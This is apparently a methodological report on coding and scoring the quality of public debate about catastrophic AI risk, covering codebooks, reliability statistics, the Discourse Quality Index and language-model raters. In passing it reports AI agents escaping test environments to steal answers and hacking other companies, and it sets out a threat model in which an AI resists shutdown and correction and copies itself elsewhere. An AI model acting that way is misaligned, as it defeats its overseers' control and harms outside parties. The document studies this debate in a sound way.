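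Suppose two coders read ten articles and record whether each one explains a mechanism. Both answer yes for two articles and no for six, and they disagree about the other two. Observed disagreement is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. Between them the coders gave 20 answers, of which 6 were yes and 14 were no. If someone drew two of those answers at random, the probability that they would differ is:

2 × (6 ÷ 20) × (14 ÷ 19) = 0.442

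Alpha is therefore 1 − (0.2 ÷ 0.442), or 0.55, even though the coders agreed on 80 percent of the articles. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.80, so these coders should rewrite their rule.

Rare codes are the hardest to apply reliably. If two coders read 100 articles, agree that one explains a mechanism and 95 do not, and disagree about four, they agree 96 percent of the time but alpha is only 0.32. This matters because catastrophic risk hardly appears in some samples of AI news. Vicsek and colleagues report that alpha generally exceeded 0.80 across their 40 variables, but it may have been lower for the rare ones. A researcher should publish alpha for each code and make sure the test articles include enough positive cases.

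High agreement between coders doesn't make a code valid. If coders counted every use of the word "superintelligence" as a mechanism, they would agree almost perfectly, but their counts wouldn't show what reasons people give.

### A codebook for catastrophic AI risk

Five codes cover most of what a reader needs to judge whether a text contains an argument:

| Code | Values | Rule for coders |
|---|---|---|
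| Mechanism | None, named, explained | A label such as "recursive self-improvement" counts as named. An explanation needs at least one step that leads from AI to the outcome. |
| Evidence | None, authority, incident, experiment or data, analogy | Record every kind present and which claim it supports. |
| Objection | None, raised, answered | An answer rebuts the objection, concedes it or narrows the claim. An attack on the objector's motives is not an answer. |
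| Probability | None, stated, stated with grounds | Someone else's estimate is not a ground by itself. |
| Action | None, general, specific | A specific proposal says who should do what. |

For each entry, coders also record who is speaking and whether the text endorses, rejects or only reports the point. The same rules apply to texts that play down the risk, where a mechanism is an explanation of why the catastrophe would not happen.

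Here is an invented passage that scores low on most of the codes:

> The people building AI are terrified of it. One of them says there is a 10 percent chance it will kill us all within a decade, and nobody knows these machines better. Politicians need to wake up before it is too late.

This invented passage scores much higher:

> An AI agent can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment to steal the answers to a test, which shows that models sometimes bypass controls to reach a goal. Sceptics reply that engineers can always cut the power. That is true while a model runs in one data centre, but not after it has copied itself elsewhere. I put the chance of a catastrophe this decade at 2 percent, which is a 20 percent chance that a model copies itself times a 10 percent chance that nobody can then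 contain it. Governments should make companies prove, before they release a model, that they can shut it down.

| Code | First passage | Second passage |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | None | Explained: avoiding shutdown, then copying itself |
| Evidence | Authority | Incident, for the claim that models bypass controls |
| Objection | None | Answered: engineers can cut the power |
| Probability | Stated | Stated with grounds |
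| Action | General | Specific: governments, proof of shutdown before release |

The second passage could still be wrong, since both of its percentages are guesses and containing an escaped model might be easy. But a reader can dispute each of its steps, whereas a reader of the first passage can only decide whether to trust an unnamed insider. The codebook gives authority its own value instead of coding it as "none" because an insider's opinion is some evidence.

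### The main arguments for the risk

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe two ways AI might cause human extinction, one of which is misuse or accident. In 2022, researchers showed that a system built to design medicines could generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. Similar methods might produce more lethal pathogens. More people might be able to attempt an attack, because language models could give them expert knowledge they lack and gene synthesis is becoming cheaper.

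The other is an AI system that pursues goals contrary to human interests. That argument has five steps:

1. People can't specify exactly what they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat.
2. Staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system is likely to pursue them whatever its purpose. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.
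3. A system that can improve AI could improve itself repeatedly and soon surpass human intelligence.
4. When people notice that the system is doing something they did not intend and try to correct it, the system resists, because a shutdown or a new goal would stop it from achieving its current one.
5. A system far more intelligent than people could anticipate and defeat their attempts to regain control.

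Each step needs its own code, because a critic can accept some and reject others. Lambert's objection about human bottlenecks, for example, concerns only the third. A text that mentions "rogue AI" but none of these steps names a mechanism without explaining it.

### Three popular arguments against it

Swoboda and colleagues also reconstruct three arguments that critics have made mostly in the press. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so the paper's replies to those arguments deserve particularly close checking.

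*The Distraction Argument* has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while advocating self-regulation, lets companies direct attention to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for hypothetical systems. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the first premise. They think ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the worry. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

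Their claim that there is no evidence of an effect on investment is too strong. Anthis and colleagues cite the well-known case of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has described Yudkowsky, an advocate of slowing AI development, as critical in the decision to start the company. One case doesn't establish a general effect, but this one concerns a company that shaped the industry.

According to *The Argument from Human Frailty*, AI is dangerous only when combined with human weaknesses such as recklessness, malice and poor regulation, and because people already have good reasons to reduce those weaknesses, they don't need to spend much on studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that society can do both, and that finding out which weaknesses matter most may require studying the extreme scenarios. They also argue that the first premise risks becoming trivial. If every careless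 decision or failure to coordinate counts as human frailty, all harm from technology comes from frailty, and we can no longer tell from the premise which measures would help.

According to the *Checkpoints for Intervention Argument*, people will have several opportunities to stop a dangerous AI. They can decline to build it, keep control of its resources, avoid fully automating the economy, deny it access to weapons or switch it off. In one version, an AI needs people as people need oxygen-producing plants. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons facilities and keep copies of itself in many places. They find the earliest checkpoint, not building the AI, more promising. But it requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and competitors to cooperate, and no leading laboratory paused when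 the open letter of March 2023 called for it.

The reply about the later checkpoints works partly because it assumes a system that already surpasses people at persuasion, planning and hacking. A critic who expects gradual progress will say that weaker systems would fail at these things first, giving people time to respond. The two sides are then disagreeing again about the third step of the argument for the risk.

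Of these arguments, only the one about checkpoints is a reason to doubt that an AI takeover could succeed. The Distraction Argument is about the effects of discussing the risk, and the Argument from Human Frailty is about where to spend money. Both could be sound even if the risk were high. Coders should therefore record whether an objection is to the claim of risk or to the attention the risk receives. If September's critics mostly objected to the attention, few of them engaged with the case for extinction, even if they wrote many articles.

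A complete list needs more than three arguments. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) catalogues 70 causal mechanisms that guests on Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast used to argue that AI does or does not pose an existential risk. The most common argument for the risk, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. The most common argument against it, made by 10 speakers, was that no credible path leads to superintelligence soon. The list also includes the argument that AI lacks the drives that would motivate it to do harm because it is designed rather than evolved.

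### New arguments and rewordings

Many attacks on the extinction warnings appeared in September 2026, and they show why counting phrases is a poor way to count arguments. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that a choice between apocalypse and redemption "asks us to ignore data centers and AI war machines". Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argued that nobody needs to wait for a future catastrophe to see AI's damage. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, complained that doomsday stories overshadowed the failure of US regulators. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, argued that apocalyptic ideas feed hype and help the industry attract the capital it wants.

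A workable rule is that two passages make the same argument if the same reply would answer both. Someone could tell Lennard, Jacobin and Bode that attention to extinction need not reduce attention to other problems. That reply would succeed or fail against all three, so they share a code, and the coder separately notes what each thinks people are neglecting. O'Connell's point needs a different reply, for example that investors were responding to ChatGPT and not to warnings. It gets its own code but isn't new either, because it belongs to the first premise of the Distraction Argument, which critics were already using in 2023.

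The number of codes also depends on how readily coders create them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) used a language model to code research papers, with rules that would also suit human coders. The model added a code only when no existing code covered a paper's central content, and it merged codes that covered the same content. It then recoded every paper from scratch using the full list. Tracking change requires this second pass, because otherwise an argument that coders first noticed in the 500th article would seem to have first appeared there, even if it was also in the tenth.

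A larger set of articles will contain more distinct arguments even if nobody is thinking of new ones. An argument that appears in 1 percent of articles has a 63 percent chance of appearing in a random sample of 100 and is almost certain to appear in a sample of 1,000. A researcher should therefore compare equal numbers of articles from each period. Suppose 100 articles from 2023 contain 12 arguments and 1,000 articles from 2026 contain 18 (invented figures). If random sets of 100 articles from 2026 contain 11 arguments on average, the range of arguments a typical reader meets has not grown. The effective number used earlier for sources can also show whether one argument dominates.

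Coders should date each argument's first appearance in the general press and its first known appearance anywhere. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) already lists the objection that safety research is impossible until a superintelligent AI exists to experiment on. A columnist who raised it in 2026 would be repeating an old objection but could still deepen public debate, since most newspaper readers have met few of the arguments that specialists consider familiar. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in a longer survey also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, supply more objections but sort them by the type of mistaken thinking supposedly involved. Coders can use their list but should discard the headings, which assume that the critics are wrong.

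### What studies of AI discourse have measured

Most studies of how people discuss AI measure topics or tone, and only one study considered here measures arguments. Allaham and colleagues' risk categories, for instance, show how often articles mention a risk but not whether they explain it.

Anthis and colleagues collected 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They represented words as points, with words used in similar contexts close together, and treated clusters as topics. They also conducted 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals, 13 of whom they interviewed in both 2021 and 2023. They concluded that people argue about AI along three main lines: whether developers should build it from explicit rules or let it learn from data, whether it is a tool or something more like a coworker,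 and whether to slow down or speed up its development.

These are real disagreements, but the text analysis can't show what reasons people gave. The words closest to the Twitter topic that the researchers labelled "Existential Risk" include "destroy", "singularity" and "wipe out". A post explaining why AI will wipe out humanity, a post explaining why it won't, and a joke about robots would all fall near that topic. A newspaper topic labelled "X-risk Campaigns" combines "doomsday" with "autonomous weapons" and the phrase "originally appeared", which probably comes from notices on republished articles.

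The interviews come closer to recording the arguments people make. Participants who discussed moral questions tended to emphasise either the benefits or the risks, and seldom weighed one against the other. One said that he stops listening when he hears words like "catastrophic". But a single researcher coded the interviews, and no one tested whether a second coder would agree. This approach is common in interpretive research and adequate for suggesting categories, but it would provide only weak evidence that people reasoned better in 2023 than in 2021.

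Anthis and colleagues also suggest that messages lose their nuance as they spread. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation" might become "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. They offer this as a plausible mechanism but did not test it. Researchers could test it with the action code by comparing the proposals in an original warning with those in the articles and posts that repeat it.

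They also cite earlier work by Gilardi and colleagues, who tracked the amount and tone of AI coverage and distinguished four narratives in it: existential risk, immediate risks to society, effective accelerationism (the view that AI development should go as fast as possible), and "balanced risks". These categories classify a text by its overall story. Both invented passages above would count as the existential risk narrative, so a shift from the first kind to the second would leave the totals unchanged.

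Vicsek and colleagues measured the tone of AI coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Three trained graduate students coded whether each article emphasised the benefits or the costs of AI, which kinds of each it mentioned, and whether it used the language of hype or disappointment. Benefits were more prominent in 46 percent of articles and costs in 37 percent. Grand promises were rarer than complaints that AI had fallen short of expectations. Fear of mass job losses appeared in five of the 208 articles, and the threat to humanity's existence in only a few. The year is a useful baseline, but the coders did not record what those few articles argued about the threat.

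Their most useful result for judging later coverage is that articles quoting only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion emphasised benefits in 71 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent for articles quoting nobody with such a stake. This difference is a good reason to record whom each article quotes, although the choice of sources may not have caused all of it. A journalist writing about a new product will naturally interview its makers, while one writing about surveillance will look elsewhere.

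The study that does measure arguments is the one by Koçak and colleagues. They used three language models to analyse podcast episodes from April 2018 to March 2026, and extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's effects along with the premises supporting each. Of these, 209 concerned existential risk: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments and looked for the premises on which they fundamentally disagreed:

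| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of fundamental disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Current facts | 39% | 19% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |

Speakers often mentioned current facts but seldom disagreed about them. They disagreed mostly about mechanism (how AI would cause or avoid a catastrophe) and about what would happen next. A researcher with time for only one code therefore has reason to choose mechanism. A news report that gives only a speaker's conclusion and credentials leaves out the part of the argument most likely to be in dispute.

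The method would need changes before anyone used it on news coverage. In 76 percent of cases the speaker left at least one premise unstated, and the models filled it in on the assumption that the speaker was being coherent. That is reasonable for comparing two positions, but it would make a bare assertion look like a reasoned argument. Podcast guests also have hours to explain themselves, but few people quoted in a newspaper do. These comparisons also pool eight years of episodes, so they don't show whether the arguments improved.

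### The case against September's coverage

Several writers argued that the press spread the extinction warnings of September 2026 without examining them. Ball points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made similar claims in *Superintelligence* in 2014, yet journalists took little interest in where the claims came from. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, criticises reporters for repeating round numbers and seldom asking for evidence or how extinction would happen. *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026) likewise says the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

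The strongest version of this charge is that a probability stated without a mechanism or grounds gives readers nothing to assess except the standing of the person who stated it. If that person works in the industry, readers are relying on someone with a stake in the subject. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Ball goes further, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, adds that the story helped companies exaggerate what their software can do and let news outlets chase clicks without challenging corporate power.

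Before the September burst, the media researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt had asked reporters, in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, to explain who is giving a warning, what framework shaped it and who funds that person's work. Weiss-Blatt names two overlapping movements, rationality and effective altruism, and says that journalists rarely mentioned the movements' largest funders.

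Parts of this criticism go too far. Bode says Coxon and others provided "zero evidence", but also says that a recent series of hacks by AI agents prompted Coxon's warning. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, treats those hacks as evidence. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reported that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta reported one such case. These incidents support the claim that agents can escape their developers' control, but not the claim that an escaped agent could kill everyone. Bode also describes the warnings as a claim that software has become sentient, but none of the five steps in the argument for the risk requires consciousness.

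The experts may have given reasons that the reports left out. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a whole book, and a short television interview has room for little more than its conclusion. This only partly excuses Coxon, whose most quoted posts mention "self-improving superintelligence" and what AI developers believe. Under the codebook, those posts name a mechanism without explaining it and rely on authority.

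A researcher can find out whether journalists or their sources left out the reasons by coding each article alongside the post, interview or book it draws on. For example, if 50 articles rely on sources that explain a mechanism, and 15 of those articles explain it too (invented figures), journalists left it out 70 percent of the time. If most of the sources only asserted the risk, the experts explained too little, although journalists could still have asked for more.

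| Claim | What to code | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters repeated probabilities without asking for grounds (Jones) | Probability and speaker, plus the questions in full interview transcripts | Most probabilities lack grounds and few interviewers ask for them |
| The claims were old (Ball) | First known appearance of each argument | Nearly all the arguments in September's articles predate 2023 |
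| Reporters deferred to insiders (Ball) | Evidence, and the speaker's employer | Authority is the only evidence in most articles, and few quote outside critics |
| Coverage left readers without answers (Linehan) | Mechanism and objection | Most articles explain no mechanism and leave objections unanswered |
| Coverage avoided corporate power (Bode) | Action, plus a code for lobbying and regulation | Few articles discuss companies' influence or propose duties for them |
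| Reporters omitted the background of those giving warnings (Weiss-Blatt in Freethink) | An added code for affiliations and funding | Few articles mention either |
| Experts gave reasons that reports left out | Mechanism and evidence in each article and its source | Sources explain mechanisms much more often than articles do |

Researchers should code affiliations and funding for sceptics as well, or they will find conflicts of interest on one side only. Following Weiss-Blatt's advice would not necessarily deepen the debate, since an article could name every funder without explaining any mechanism. Details of affiliations and funding are most useful when an argument rests only on authority, because readers then have to decide whom to trust.

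The critics' own articles belong in the sample too. Jones cites technology leaders' poor record of prediction as a reason to doubt the warnings. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years, and Mark Zuckerberg expected people to work and shop in the metaverse. A coder would record this as evidence by analogy. It is fairly weak because other people made those forecasts, which were about commercial success and have little bearing on whether an AI system would resist a shutdown.

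## Scoring the quality of debate, by hand and by machine

Two speakers can each give good reasons and never respond to each other. A list of their arguments would not show this, so political scientists and psychologists have devised scales for rating how people argue. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) presents the best known, the Discourse Quality Index. It is based on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it after an open exchange of reasons.

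### The Discourse Quality Index

Coders treat each speech or interruption as a separate unit. They first look for a demand, meaning a proposal about what someone should or should not decide. They skip speeches without one and score the rest on seven items:

| Item | Codes |
|---|---|
| Participation | 0: a formal decision cuts the speaker off, or the speaker objects to an interruption; 1: normal participation |
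| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason with no link to the demand, or only illustrations; 2: one complete argument; 3: two or more complete arguments |
| Content of justification | 0: the interests of particular groups; 1: neutral; 2a: the greatest good for the greatest number; 2b: help for the least advantaged (a speech can receive several of these codes) |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0: only negative remarks; 1: neither positive nor negative; 2: at least one positive remark |
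| Respect for other people's demands | The same three codes |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them; 1: mentions and disparages them; 2: mentions them neutrally; 3: says something positive about them |
| Constructive politics | 0: holds to a position; 1: offers a compromise that belongs in another debate; 2: offers a compromise that fits this one |

"Congress should ban superintelligence" scores 0 for level of justification. Adding that Geoffrey Hinton is worried raises the score only to 1, because the speaker hasn't explained how a ban would address his worry. "Nobody could correct a system that outwits its overseers, so Congress should stop companies from building one" scores 2 because it is a complete argument.

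Two of the rules are a poor fit for debate about catastrophic AI risk. The first is that a speech must contain a demand to be scored, which excludes forecasts, so Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade would receive no score. A researcher would have to widen "demand" to "claim", and say so when publishing the results. The second is the item on counterarguments, which measures tone more than substance. In Steenbergen and colleagues' example debate, a minister earned the top code for replying to an objection about pensions that it was "an important issue" which a review was discussing with actuaries. A speaker who refuted the objection in neutral language would have scored lower.

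That debate, on women's issues, took place in the British House of Commons in February 1998. Two of the index's developers separately coded its 56 relevant speeches and agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or 91 percent. But a third of those judgements were on items where the score never varied. For instance, no speaker offered a compromise, so every speech scored 0 for constructive politics. Without these judgements, agreement falls to 87 percent. Agreement on level of justification was 73 percent, and there were only five speeches to which both coders thought the item on counterarguments applied.

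Adding the items into one total makes sense only if they rise and fall together. In the Commons debate, speeches with better justifications also tended to appeal to the common good and show respect for groups. Respect for other people's demands tended to fall as these scores rose, at least in the nine speeches scored on every item. Bächtiger and Lindell also point out that research has produced no threshold separating high quality from low. A total is therefore useful for comparing similar debates, but it can't show that any one of them was good.

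### Whether the index rewards good manners

Critics object that scales like this favour people who speak in a calm, formal style. Liu (2026), in *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, cites Young, and Polletta and Lee, who argue that personal testimony and emotion also belong in deliberation. The critics are partly right. Under the coding rules, a story on its own counts as an illustration, so it can't score above 1 for justification. When one member of the Commons suggested in 1998 that women should be responsible for women's issues, another asked whether Parliament would be going backwards if it "started to create man-free zones". The coders gave the question the lowest code for respect because it was sarcastic, although it also contains an argument about consistency. In a debate on AI, a company's lobbyist could outscore a frightened engineer or an angry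 illustrator without having better reasons.

The index has no item for politeness, which is part of the reply. Steenbergen and colleagues left it out because parliaments impose courtesies such as "the honourable Lady", which are weak evidence of real respect. They also recommend that coders take notes on humour, which the codes don't cover. Some later instruments give credit for personal stories, which Bächtiger, Steenbergen and colleagues (2010) associate with a broader conception of deliberation. A defender can add that contempt does damage because people stop listening to those who insult them.

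These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it, since a sarcastic argument still loses points and a story still counts for little as a reason. The best remedy is to publish the score for each item separately, so that readers can see when a speech was rude but well argued, which a total would hide.

### Integrative complexity

Psychologists more often use integrative complexity, which scores whether a speaker recognises several viewpoints and connects them. Coders usually rate each paragraph from 1 to 7, with even numbers for borderline cases:

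| Score | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only one viewpoint | AI will escape our control, and anyone who denies it is a fool. |
| 3 | Two or more viewpoints, unconnected | AI may escape our control, though sceptics are right that it still depends on people. |
| 5 | Viewpoints connected | AI still depends on people, as sceptics say, but companies save money by removing that dependence, so the safeguard weakens as AI becomes more useful. |
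| 7 | A wider principle that explains how the connections work | A paragraph that also explains which kinds of technology lose their safeguards through competition, which keep them, and why AI could go either way. |

The scale works equally well for forecasts and for demands, so it is easier to apply to extinction claims than the Discourse Quality Index. Scores also don't depend on which side a statement takes, so a sceptical argument with the same structure as the third example would also receive a 5.

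A high score does not mean that a speaker is right. Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that before the American Civil War, abolitionists, like the firmest defenders of slavery, wrote with less integrative complexity than political moderates did.

### The Munk debate of 2023

In June 2023, the Canadian series Munk Debates put the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" to an audience in Toronto. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against it.

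Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agrees with the motion, complained afterwards that all four speakers and the moderator kept arguing about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it. The motion mentions neither. Byrnes wrote that if astronomers found a giant meteor on course to hit Earth in 2123, nobody would hesitate to call it an existential threat.

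The complaint is mostly fair, but timing is somewhat relevant. Mitchell denied that there was any existential risk in the foreseeable future, and if human-level AI were centuries away, someone could reasonably say that today's research does not yet pose a threat. A prediction about timelines addresses the motion only if the speaker connects it to the threat in this way. The Discourse Quality Index wouldn't capture this difference, because two complete arguments earn a 3 whether they are about timelines or the threat. A researcher scoring a debate with a fixed motion should also code whether each argument is relevant to the motion.

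One exchange shows what integrative complexity would add. LeCun argued that there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio argued that people should acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. Byrnes compares this to an outside observer who rightly says that fires rarely spread through modern cities and a fire chief who rightly treats that possibility as extremely serious. A speaker who repeated either position alone would score 1, but one who connected them by saying that the danger stays small only while enough people work on it would score about 5.

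The audience voted for the motion by 67 to 33 percent before the debate and by 64 to 36 percent after it. Munk Debates awards victory to the side that gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell won.

This shift of three points does not measure the quality of the debate. The vote can stay the same when both sides argue superbly, and a joke or a misleading statistic can move it a long way. The net figure also doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Three percent of the audience might have switched to the opposition and nobody the other way, or 20 percent might have switched to the opposition and 17 percent the other way. People also disagreed about whether the motion concerned the next decade or the next century, so some may have changed their reading of the question rather than their view of AI. Asking voters for the best argument on the side they rejected would show more about what they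 had learned.

### Speeches and bills on superintelligence

The index works best in legislatures, because members speak about proposals and official reporters record what they say. But nobody appears to have published index scores for speeches on superintelligence in the US Congress or the UK Parliament. Liu's study of the House of Commons covers debates on policing, surveillance and terrorism. The material available on Congress is enough to roughly separate mentions of the risk, reasoned speeches about it and legislation.

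Mentions are the easiest to find. *What Washington Says About AGI*, published in January 2026, used one language model to research every member of Congress's public statements on AI and another to score how worried each member was about existential risk. The search found no substantial quotations about AI for 151 members. The author calls the method subjective and noisy, and gives no evidence of checking the scores against human coding.

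Representative Ted Lieu's remark that AI could "destroy the world, literally" is only a mention of the risk. Representative Don Beyer went further and raised two objections, that human-level AI is far away and that "we can always unplug it". *What Washington Says About AGI* praises this as critical thinking. But in the quoted passage, Beyer answers neither objection and says only that he doesn't want to be "calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously". Coders would give the passage a 1 for respect for counterarguments because it disparages the people who raise the objections. His full remarks may well deserve a higher score.

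Searching for alarming words would produce false matches. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) reports that a House subcommittee's roundtable in April turned to existential concerns, but several of the worries it lists are about other things, such as federal workers pasting sensitive data into chatbots and people using AI to make pornographic images of others. The researcher also has to separate members' statements from witnesses'. The record of a House hearing from June 2025 describes superintelligence as a race of "humanity against time and our own creation", but the phrase comes from a witness's written testimony (Beall, 2025).

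One commentary on that hearing is titled *Congress Asks Better Questions*. If that is right, the index would miss most of the improvement, because coders skip questions that contain no demand. Hearings consist largely of questions, and asking a company how it would shut down a runaway system is a good way to deepen a debate. It would be better to code hearings for whether members ask for a mechanism or evidence, and whether witnesses answer.

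Speeches on the floor of either chamber suit the index better. The Congressional Record (2026) prints one that Senator Bernie Sanders gave about AI and robotics on 25 February, so anyone can score it. But a single speech is not an exchange, and the Kashmir Reader reports that Sanders has complained that Congress has had no serious debate on the existential threat. Coders could test that complaint by counting how many other members replied to him and checking whether they took up his reasons.

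Legislation shows that a member has committed to a specific proposal. On 3 September 2026, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and was again calling for a pause in advanced AI development. The bill became the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not passed. Sanders announced it five days before Coxon resigned, so Coxon's post cannot have prompted it. Introducing a bill takes only one willing member, so researchers should also record how far each bill gets, from introduction through hearings and committee votes to a vote of the whole chamber. They should record this separately from the quality of the speeches about the bill, because good debate does not guarantee that a bill passes and poor debate does not prevent it.

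### AQuA, an early automated score

Coding a single debate by hand can take weeks, so researchers have tried to automate it. Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *AQuA*, trained 20 small add-ons to the language model BERT on about 13,000 German comments, mostly from the Facebook pages of news outlets. Each add-on rates one feature of a comment, such as justification or sarcasm, from 0 to 3. The score is a weighted sum, rescaled to run from 0 to 5:

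raw score = sum of (weight × rating) over the 20 features

AQuA = 5 × (raw score + 1.67) ÷ 6.66

The weights come from 1,742 comments that both experts and members of the public had judged. Each weight is the correlation between the experts' ratings of a feature and the public's judgment of whether the comment enriched the discussion. Proposing a solution has the largest weight, 0.40, followed by justification at 0.29. Personal stories have a weight of 0.11, which partly answers the objection about style. A comment rated 3, the maximum, for relevance and justification and 0 for everything else has a raw score of 3 × 0.21 + 3 × 0.29 = 1.5, and an AQuA score of about 2.4.

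Some of AQuA's weights are unsuitable for measuring whether a debate has deepened. Referring to the content of other comments slightly lowers a comment's score, and so does asking a genuine question. When Behrendt and colleagues applied AQuA to a European discussion of migration, the three lowest-scoring comments were all either questions or a moderator inviting someone to speak. A reporter who asked how AI would cause extinction would lose points for asking. Remarks about another user's personal characteristics have a high positive weight of 0.21, but only one of the comments used to calculate that weight contained such a remark.

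AQuA identified constructive comments fairly well in a Canadian collection, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.82. That score somewhat overstates its performance, because Behrendt and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on those same comments.

In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), groups of language models deliberating with one another averaged 2.94 on AQuA, almost the same as the 2.98 of human participants in a European citizens' discussion. If chatbots write a growing share of online comments, average quality scores could therefore hold steady or rise while fewer people do any reasoning.

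### Language models as raters

Since 2024, researchers have increasingly scored debate by giving a general-purpose language model the written scoring rules. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), a model classifies each chat message three times as relevant or irrelevant to the policy under discussion, and the majority result counts. It then scores each relevant message three times on seven items, and the researchers average the three scores for each item and add up the averages. Repetition reduces random variation, but a model that misapplies a rule will usually do so all three times.

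Bosley (2024), in *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale*, tested several models on about 1,000 speeches from the US Congress that experts had scored with the Discourse Quality Index. The best versions of the main models matched the experts' codes exactly 64 to 68 percent of the time and were off by about half a point on average. Bosley called this human-level or better, assuming that an average error of one point on a scale from 0 to 4 corresponds to good agreement between people. That assumption is too generous, because if the five codes were equally common, a rater who gave every speech a 2 without reading it would be off by only 1.2 points on average. In the published version, Bosley (2025) reports that agreement was comparable to that of human coders on standard reliability measures and improved little after 25 to 50 worked examples.

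Liu compared four models with two human coders on 200 short Commons speeches, and rewrote the item on counterarguments so that only a substantive reply gets the top code. The table gives two measures of agreement that correct for chance, weighted kappa and AC1. Weighted kappa can fall towards zero when almost every speech has the same code, while AC1 stays high.

| Item | Two humans (AC1) | Models and lead human coder (AC1) | Two humans (weighted kappa) |
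|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 |

Liu concludes that the models could serve as a second coder on all three items, and as the only coder on justification and respect. The models came close to the human standard, but that standard was low. On counterarguments, one person gave the top code to 48 percent of speeches and the other to 1 percent, so a model's agreement with either is little evidence of whether speakers answered objections. Liu reasonably attributes this to the wording of the rule, not the models, and suggests adding examples of the disputed cases.

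A larger test found the same weakness. In *From DQI to C-DQI*, Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) had six models score 100 committee meetings of the Israeli parliament. With the original index, the models' average agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.40, and on level of justification it was 0.08, barely better than chance. When another model wrote new rules after reading transcripts, agreement rose to between 0.57 and 0.58. But those rules replaced justification with items on which models agree easily, such as procedural decorum, which probably explains at least some of the improvement.

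Under every set of rules, the ranking of meetings correlated at about 0.6 with a separate measure of quality, but that measure was also a language model's judgement. It matched human verdicts on 82 percent of 50 test exchanges, after Shizgal and colleagues had discarded the exchanges on which people disagreed.

Models can already rate civility at scale. Giving reasons and answering objections are much closer to what depth means, but neither models nor people have shown reliable agreement when scoring them under the existing rules. Better models may help, but the rules also need to be clear enough for two careful readers to apply them the same way.

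### How classification errors distort trends

Even a fairly accurate classifier can misstate a trend. Sensitivity is another name for recall (the share of relevant texts found), and specificity is the share of texts without the feature that the classifier correctly leaves out. The observed share mixes correct detections with false alarms:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

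Solving for the true share gives the same correction as for machine-written replies, now in terms of shares:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For instance, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 might find that the share of articles explaining a mechanism rose from 15 to 20 percent. The true shares are 0.05 ÷ 0.7, or about 7 percent, and 0.10 ÷ 0.7, or about 14 percent. The true share doubled, although the uncorrected share rose by only a third.

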